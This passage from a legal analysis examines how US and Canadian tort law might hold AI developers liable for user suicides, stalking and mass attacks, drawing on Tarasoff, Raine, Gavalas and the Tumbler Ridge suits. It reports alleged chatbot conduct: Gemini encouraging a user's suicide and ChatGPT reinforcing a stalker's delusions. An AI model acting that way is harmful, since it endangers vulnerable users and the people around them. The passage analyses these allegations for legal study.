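RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), which Ramakrishnan co-wrote, applies existing law to attacks and accidents on a much larger scale. It starts from the general duty of reasonable care and warns that developers who take weak precautions in storing, testing or deploying advanced systems could face substantial liability, while careful developers would face less. This is a sensible account of the default position, but a court that follows *Hamilton* might reject the duty before it examines the precautions.

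Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that courts should treat creating powerful systems nobody understands as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals. The developer would then be strictly liable, meaning it would pay for the harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

Strict liability alone could not make a developer pay in full for a disaster that bankrupts it or leaves no working courts. Weil therefore also proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that warn of such a disaster. Suppose a developer's conduct carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster whose uncollectable cost is $10 trillion, so the expected cost is $1 billion. If the same conduct has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident that reaches court, punitive damages of $10 billion in that case would add the missing $1 billion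 to the developer's expected liability.

The figures in that example are invented, and judges in a real case would have very little basis for choosing any. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed ten times the compensation, and has barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuries to people outside the case. Misuse is also a problem for Weil, because the Third Restatement reserves strict liability for activities that remain highly dangerous "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors", and someone who uses a model to commit murder is not exercising reasonable care. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it can take account of benefits to people other than the developer. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for every misuse but collect only part of its model's value to society.

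Abungu (2026) would keep negligence but make duty easier to establish. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* concerns injuries caused by autonomous AI agents, where a developer may argue that nobody could have predicted the strange sequence of events that led to the harm. Abungu thinks courts should leave existing law alone where it already favours plaintiffs. Elsewhere, they should decide duty by broad categories and consider the detailed facts of each case only under breach and proximate cause.

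If Abungu's analysis were applied to human crimes, which are not its main subject, the question at the duty stage would be whether a developer should anticipate that people will use its model to attack others, and it plainly should. But the *Hamilton* court's worry about an unlimited class of plaintiffs would remain, because the court did not think foreseeability was enough to create a duty.

### What California nearly required

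California's legislature tried to impose a duty of care by statute with SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks that their models would cause or "materially enable" critical harms, such as mass casualties from certain weapons or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer could not have avoided liability by arguing that someone else committed the crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, an exception similar to OpenAI's argument about public information.

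California's attorney general, not victims, would have enforced SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large and expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, mainly requires transparency. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The statute protects whistleblowers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't impose a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent an attack, so victims still depend on the common law. But a plaintiff could use a developer's published framework as evidence of which risks the developer foresaw and which precautions it considered reasonable.

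By contrast, an Illinois bill backed by OpenAI, SB 3444, would limit frontier developers' liability for "critical harms" (Hoodline, 2026).

### A mass-casualty case, step by step

Suppose Alder, the invented chatbot company whose user attacked a railway station, now hosts a far more capable model. An attacker with little expertise uses it for several weeks to get past obstacles he could not overcome alone. He then kills 10,000 people, and the victims' families sue.

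Duty is a real obstacle in New York, where Alder will cite *Hamilton*, and a smaller one in Florida or California. The families can argue, as the injured traveller could, that Alder's own conduct increased the risk. They will also say that Alder had tested the model for this danger. If it had, it can hardly claim that the general type of attack was unforeseeable.

The families must then prove breach. Under Judge Learned Hand's test, a precaution is necessary if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the harm's size. A safeguard that lowers the chance of this attack by 1 in 10,000 saves one life on average, and US agencies value a life at somewhat more than $10 million when they assess regulations. By this test, Alder should adopt the safeguard if it costs less than that, counting the inconvenience to honest scientists whom the model would refuse. Precautions that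 protect against several kinds of attack are easier to justify. The calculation is only as reliable as the estimate of the probability, and expert witnesses will disagree about that by factors of a hundred.

To avoid some of this uncertainty, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts adopt a negligence rule similar to the malfunction doctrine in products liability, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. If a model behaved in a way closely analogous to a serious crime, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance, the families could take their case to a jury without further evidence of what Alder's engineers did wrong.

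Causation would probably be the main dispute in the hosted case. The families may be able to prove from Alder's logs what the attacker got from the model, but they must also show that he would not have succeeded without it. On proximate cause, Alder will cite the fertiliser cases and argue that a deliberate massacre breaks the chain of causation. The families will rely on *Weirum* to answer that if Alder was careless in failing to guard against this kind of misuse, the misuse cannot excuse it. That answer seems right to the extent that the families prove this specific carelessness, but it is much weaker if they can show only that Alder offered a capable chatbot.

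Now suppose Alder published the model's weights, a stranger removed its safeguards, and the attacker ran the altered model on his own computer. This case looks more like *Hamilton*, because a useful product passed through other hands to an unknown criminal. However, Alder knew when it published the weights that people could remove the safeguards.

To prove breach, the families might show that Alder tested only the version that refused dangerous requests and never the version without safeguards, or that it released everything at once when it could have begun with a small group of researchers. A jury would weigh that against the benefits of open release, many of which go to people who never pay Alder anything. Proximate cause is the largest obstacle, because two other people made deliberate choices between the release and the deaths. There may also be no logs, so the families could struggle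 to prove which model the attacker used.

Alder might win both cases, but for different reasons. When it hosts the model, its best defence may be that the attacker didn't need the model. When it publishes the weights, it can also blame everyone who handled the model afterwards. This gives a company worried only about lawsuits a reason to give up control of its model, which is an awkward result if keeping control would have prevented the attack.

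### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan's most troubling objection is that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating risks or disclosing what they find, even if courts get all these doctrines right. Developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do, and society relies on them to discover the risks, but every alarming test result could become evidence that the developer foresaw a danger. Ramakrishnan calls liability without prior regulation "in certain respects perverse".

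In *Doe*, for example, the alleged safety flag is among the plaintiff's best evidence, and it would not exist if the company had no system for detecting dangerous users. Outsiders cannot easily make up for what a company chooses not to learn. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that frontier developers' practices are often highly opaque.

One reply is that negligence also depends on what a defendant should have known, so a developer that skips standard tests may be careless for that reason alone. This works reasonably well for tests that the rest of the industry already runs, but badly for new risks, where the plaintiff would have to prove what a test that nobody ran would have shown. Abungu's categorical approach would help a little, because a duty based on a broad type of harm would not depend on what was in the developer's files, though those files would still be evidence of breach.

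Under Weil's strict liability proposal, a developer would pay for harm whether or not it knew of the danger, so finding the danger early would save it money. But test results could help a plaintiff prove causation or justify punitive damages. Federal evidence rules generally do not protect tests done before an accident, though they stop plaintiffs from using repairs made afterward to prove negligence.

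SB 1047 would have given a developer some credit for investigating, by making the rigour of its investigations relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan wants regulators or neutral outside experts to ensure that developers investigate properly before anyone gets hurt. SB 53 only partly meets that aim, because each developer writes its own framework and no outside auditor has to approve it.

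## What a company owes once it knows of a danger

If a judge finds that a chatbot did not create or increase a risk, the company's knowledge of the danger does not by itself oblige it to act. The injured person must then show that the company had an affirmative duty. Plaintiffs have tried to base one on the company's relationship with its user and on the safety reviews it runs. They could also draw on the rules about what manufacturers must do after selling a dangerous product.

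### Therapists, pastors and chatbots

The starting point is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a university hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians asked campus police to detain him, but the officers released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar later killed her.

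Her parents' suit failed on demurrer, but the California Supreme Court revived the claim against the therapists. It held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine, or under the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. This duty came from their relationship with the patient. The court found that the campus officers, who had also heard about the threat, owed Tarasoff no duty because they had no such relationship with Poddar.

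Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect potential victims and 17 that only permit them to. California has narrowed the duty by statute, so that a therapist is liable only if the patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police.

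The same court refused to extend such duties to pastors in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, 24, died by suicide after pastors at his church counselled him, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The trial judge ended the case after hearing the parents' evidence. The Supreme Court upheld that decision, holding that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional. Earlier cases had imposed a duty to prevent suicide on hospitals treating patients in their care, and the pastors had no comparable control over Nally. The justices also worried that liability would discourage people from offering such counselling.

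A chatbot provider looks more like the pastors in that it has no licence to treat anyone, it cannot confine a user, and most users do not come to it for treatment. But the worry about discouraging volunteers is weak when the counsellor is a company selling subscriptions. The company may also have a record of every conversation, and it can change how the chatbot responds or close a user's account.

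A later California case, *Regents v. Superior Court* (2018), helps plaintiffs more. The state's Supreme Court found a special relationship between universities and their students in class. It said that in such relationships, one side usually depends on the other for protection, and the other has superior control over the means of providing it. The relationships also tend to have defined boundaries and to benefit the defendant. An AI company has the control and the benefit, but a service open to almost everyone has no obvious boundary. Dependence varies from user to user, so a court could reasonably find that the company has a special relationship with a lonely teenager who confides in a chatbot every night, but not with someone who uses it to fix spreadsheets.

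### *Raine* and *Gavalas*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that no meaningful intervention followed, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by the family's law firm, Edelson PC. The negligence counts in Tech Justice Law Project's *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* concern the chatbot's design and the lack of warnings, so the family is mainly pleading misfeasance. The flags would matter more if a judge rejected that theory.

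OpenAI replied that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported the company's claims that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. If ChatGPT made those referrals, it did what Nally's parents said the pastors should have done. The family would have to argue that a company with this much information owed their son more than referrals, such as ending the conversations or contacting an adult.

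In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* grouped *Raine* with eleven other ChatGPT cases. It paused challenges to the complaints until a coordination judge took over, so it did not address duty.

In *Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026, a father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot formed a romantic relationship with his son Jonathan and encouraged him to take his own life. The complaint also alleges that Google's systems flagged Jonathan's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and that Google never restricted it. Lior thinks these flags could support a duty to protect Jonathan, perhaps by limiting his access or alerting someone.

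The thirty-eight flags show only that software matched conversations to the broad category "sensitive content." In *Tarasoff*, by contrast, clinicians had met the patient and judged him dangerous. The father's case would be much stronger if a Google employee had read the conversations, or if Google's own rules required someone to read them after so many flags.

Legislators have started to impose some duties directly. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If operators know a user is a child, they must also remind the child at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.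 People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 therefore requires some companies to make the kind of referral that *Nally* did not require of pastors. It does not require them to call the police or a parent, and it has no specific provision for users who threaten other people. Because the statute leaves other legal duties in place, a company that follows it can still face a negligence claim.

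### Tumbler Ridge

The litigation over the Tumbler Ridge shooting is a better test of *Tarasoff* because OpenAI employees had reviewed the shooter's account. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in northern British Columbia, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence. The company did not tell the police, and she opened a second account. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

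The plaintiffs allege that two of the employees who reviewed the first account believed she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI says it concluded the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying police. Lior describes that threshold as evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

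An early suit in British Columbia's Supreme Court alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of the planning, Fortune (2026) reported in March. Most of the later suits went to the federal court in San Francisco. Thirty new plaintiffs sued at the start of September, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

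The province filed its own suit on 21 September, alleging that OpenAI's leaders overruled the review team and that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the attack. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said the conversations were "so alarming" that they triggered an internal review (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

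OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in Canada. It said in its September motions that the shooting involved British Columbia's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools, and that the province's courts and jurors were best placed to judge them (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It also said that much of the evidence about causation was beyond a California court's subpoena power (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The list of institutions suggests that OpenAI will probably contest causation by arguing that others had chances to intervene and that a call in June might have changed nothing the following February.

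The individual plaintiffs answered in November that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's rules on wrongful-death claims might allow some families to recover little more than funeral costs. American federal courts usually give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court than to a local plaintiff's, which helps OpenAI. But the plaintiffs' central complaint is about a decision made at OpenAI, in which California has an obvious interest. If OpenAI wins on this point, the American cases could end without any ruling on duty.

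On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had relied on *Tarasoff* and argued that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users. According to McIntyre, OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law.

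That reply is right about the statute, but the statute only limits when therapists are liable. It does not rule out a special relationship between someone else and a dangerous person. Stacey still has to show that OpenAI had one. *Tarasoff* weakens Stacey's case here, because the court held that the campus officers had no duty to warn even though they knew about the threat and had briefly detained Poddar.

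*Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) is also a problem for Stacey. A county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The California Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the parents' suit because he had not identified a particular child, and because it thought general warnings to the neighbourhood would do little good. The second reason is weaker in Tumbler Ridge because the plaintiffs say OpenAI should have told police about one known person, and police can visit a suspect without knowing whom she plans to attack.

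Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the federal cases, does not appear to have ruled on the forum or the duty by 5 December 2026. On 3 December she ordered OpenAI's chat logs unsealed, apart from narrow redactions and the conversations about weapons and explosives, which the parties must discuss further. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy statute, applied to ChatGPT, CP24 reported. Although the order concerned public access to court records, it could make it harder for OpenAI to argue later that the statute stopped it from warning anyone.

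A court might also have to apply Canadian law, whose leading case on failure to act is *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006). A guest drove home drunk from a party and hit another car, killing one passenger and paralysing Zoe Childs. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts owed her no duty. Canadian courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable and the relationship close enough to support a duty, then whether wider policy reasons outweigh it. If the complaint is about a failure to act, foreseeability is not enough. The court described three situations in which a duty may arise:

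- the defendant attracts people to an obvious risk that it created or controls;
- the defendant supervises someone vulnerable, as a parent or teacher does;
- the defendant performs a public function or runs a business that carries responsibilities to the public.

Taverns are in the last group because they profit from serving customers and can monitor how much those customers drink. OpenAI also monitors its customers and earns money from them, so the families would probably compare it to a tavern. OpenAI could answer that a tavern supplies the alcohol that makes the driver dangerous. That answer is strong if a court has already found that ChatGPT did not add to the danger.

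### The case for a narrow duty to warn

Lior proposes that courts adapt *Tarasoff* for AI companies, starting with conversations that automated systems have already flagged as dangerous. Under this proposal, Tumbler Ridge would be a relatively straightforward case, because software flagged the account and people then reviewed it. Lior also argues that a duty to warn would conflict less with an AI company's other obligations than with a therapist's. Therapists have to break a professional promise of confidentiality to warn anyone, whereas chatbot users have weaker privacy protections. That is true of the law today, but weak privacy protection is an uncomfortable reason to disclose more.

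False alarms are the most practical objection. Trained therapists are poor at predicting violence, and content moderators have less training and have never met the user. The problem is much worse at scale. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to the plaintiffs' petition for coordination in the Superior Court of California. Suppose that one in a million of them is planning an attack, and that a filter catches 99% of those users but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag about 693 dangerous users and about 700,000 harmless ones, so roughly 999 of every 1,000 flags would be wrong. Human reviewers could remove most of the errors, but if they missed even 1% of them, the company would report about 7,000 innocent people to the police. Some of those people would be in distress, and a police visit could endanger them.

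Another objection is that a broad duty would encourage companies to read more conversations and pass more of them to governments. Lior notes that this might violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. A possible compromise is to follow federal law on child sexual abuse material, which requires online services to report such material once they know of it but does not require them to search for it. A duty to report credible threats could work the same way, although identifying an illegal image is usually much easier than predicting what a person will do.

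Most chatbot users who talk about violence don't name a victim, and courts disagree about whether a victim must be identifiable. *Doe v. OpenAI* avoids that problem. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, Doe says she reported her stalker to OpenAI herself, and that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. A duty to warn would not help Doe, who already knew about the danger. She would need a duty to protect, which OpenAI might have met by suspending the account.

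The hardest objection to answer is that a company could avoid the duty by not monitoring at all. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness. But to do that, a court would have to hold the company responsible for threats it should have found. The duty would then no longer be limited to what its systems flagged and its staff reviewed, and the company would again have a reason to read everyone's messages. A legislature could address both problems much more easily than a judge deciding one family's case, by setting a minimum level of monitoring and requiring companies to report only what that monitoring finds.

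### When a safety review becomes an undertaking

A company that has no duty to look for dangerous users may take on that duty if it starts looking for them. The duty would arise from an undertaking, a basis that plaintiffs have begun to plead. For example, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a count for negligent undertaking.

Running a safety team probably does not create a legal duty by itself. The Restatement rule for protecting third parties covers services provided to someone else, and OpenAI can argue that it reviews accounts to enforce its own terms of use. A plaintiff must usually also show that the company's conduct increased the danger or that someone relied on the service, and the families in Tumbler Ridge would find both difficult. Nobody at the school knew about the review, so nobody gave up other protection because of it. The ban did not obviously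 make Van Rootselaar more dangerous, although the families might find evidence in the logs that it did.

The province has tried to allege something closer to a promise. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI "proudly represented that ChatGPT was safe" and "assumed the risk" by staying silent, as Weichel reported. A general statement that a product is safe is a weak undertaking because it does not specify what the company will do about a particular threat.

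Specific promises expose companies to more legal risk. In 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify a parent when it detects signs that a teenager may be in serious distress. Suppose a mother lets her son use ChatGPT alone because she expects to be notified, and a reviewer sees an obvious crisis but nobody tells her. She relied on a particular protection, much as parents rely on a school's crossing guard. An undertaking claim would therefore be plausible even if OpenAI had no duty to offer the controls. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI also pledged better detection of repeat offenders and procedures for referring threats to police, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Those pledges came too late for the Tumbler Ridge victims to rely on, but a future victim might cite them.

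Plaintiffs will need to plead such claims carefully because of *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009). A woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and she said that a Yahoo employee had promised to have them removed. The Ninth Circuit held that section 230 barred her negligent-undertaking claim, because removing someone else's posts is a publisher's job. But it let her pursue a separate claim based on the promise. Calling the police is less like publishing than removing a profile is, so section 230 may protect AI companies less here.

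Because of the requirement of reliance or added danger, a company that reviews accounts quietly and badly will often owe no more than one that never reviews them. This is harsh on victims, but it avoids punishing companies for trying, and so weakens their incentive to run fewer safety reviews.

### Warnings, updates and recalls

The Third Restatement's volume on products liability offers another way to argue for a duty to act on new information. It applies only if a court treats the AI system as a product, which courts have not settled. Under section 10, a seller is liable for failing to warn people after a sale if a reasonable seller would have warned them, which requires four conditions:

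1. The seller knows or reasonably should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. The seller can communicate the warning effectively, and the recipients can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The recall rule in section 11 is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered the recall under a statute or regulation, or the seller undertook one voluntarily, and in either case the seller then acted unreasonably. The drafters feared that otherwise every safety improvement would expose manufacturers to demands to recall their older models. Some states go further. California's standard jury instructions allow a negligence claim for failing to recall or retrofit a product if a reasonable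 manufacturer would have done so.

A company that hosts its model can easily meet most of the conditions for a warning. It can show every user a message the same day, and it often has their email address or phone number. If it learns that a particular version tends to reinforce delusions, it could warn users and any parents whose contact details it has. Warnings are less useful when the danger is that the user will hurt someone else. Telling Van Rootselaar that ChatGPT might encourage violence would not have protected the school, and OpenAI could not have identified the victims to warn them.

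The reasons for a narrow recall rule mostly don't apply to a hosted model. A car maker has to find thousands of owners and persuade them to visit a garage, but an AI company can replace its model for everyone at once. The company also supplies the service again each day, so a court could treat continuing to offer a version known to be dangerous as a new act of distribution and apply the ordinary rules on design and warnings. Doe's complaint, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), already criticises OpenAI's decision to deploy GPT-4o, an older model, on the ground that the company had "removed safeguards" against false premises.

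Withdrawing a model still has drawbacks. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. A sudden withdrawal might also harm some of the dependent users it is meant to protect. A court asking what a reasonable company would do should therefore also consider smaller changes, such as stronger safeguards, limits on long conversations or a gradual move to a newer model.

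A developer that has released its model's weights can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Even a government recall order could not change that. The developer can publish a safer version, but users don't have to install it.

A duty to warn can still help when a developer cannot retrieve its released weights, but only if the warning goes to people who can use it to reduce the danger. Suppose a developer discovers that its model gives dangerous medical advice in certain conversations. It could warn the hospitals and app companies it knows are using the model, and they could add safeguards or stop using it. If it discovers instead that the model is unusually good at helping with weapons, a public warning would reach the people most likely to misuse the model, and they might learn from it which model to choose.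 The developer could warn governments privately, but they could not retrieve the copies either.
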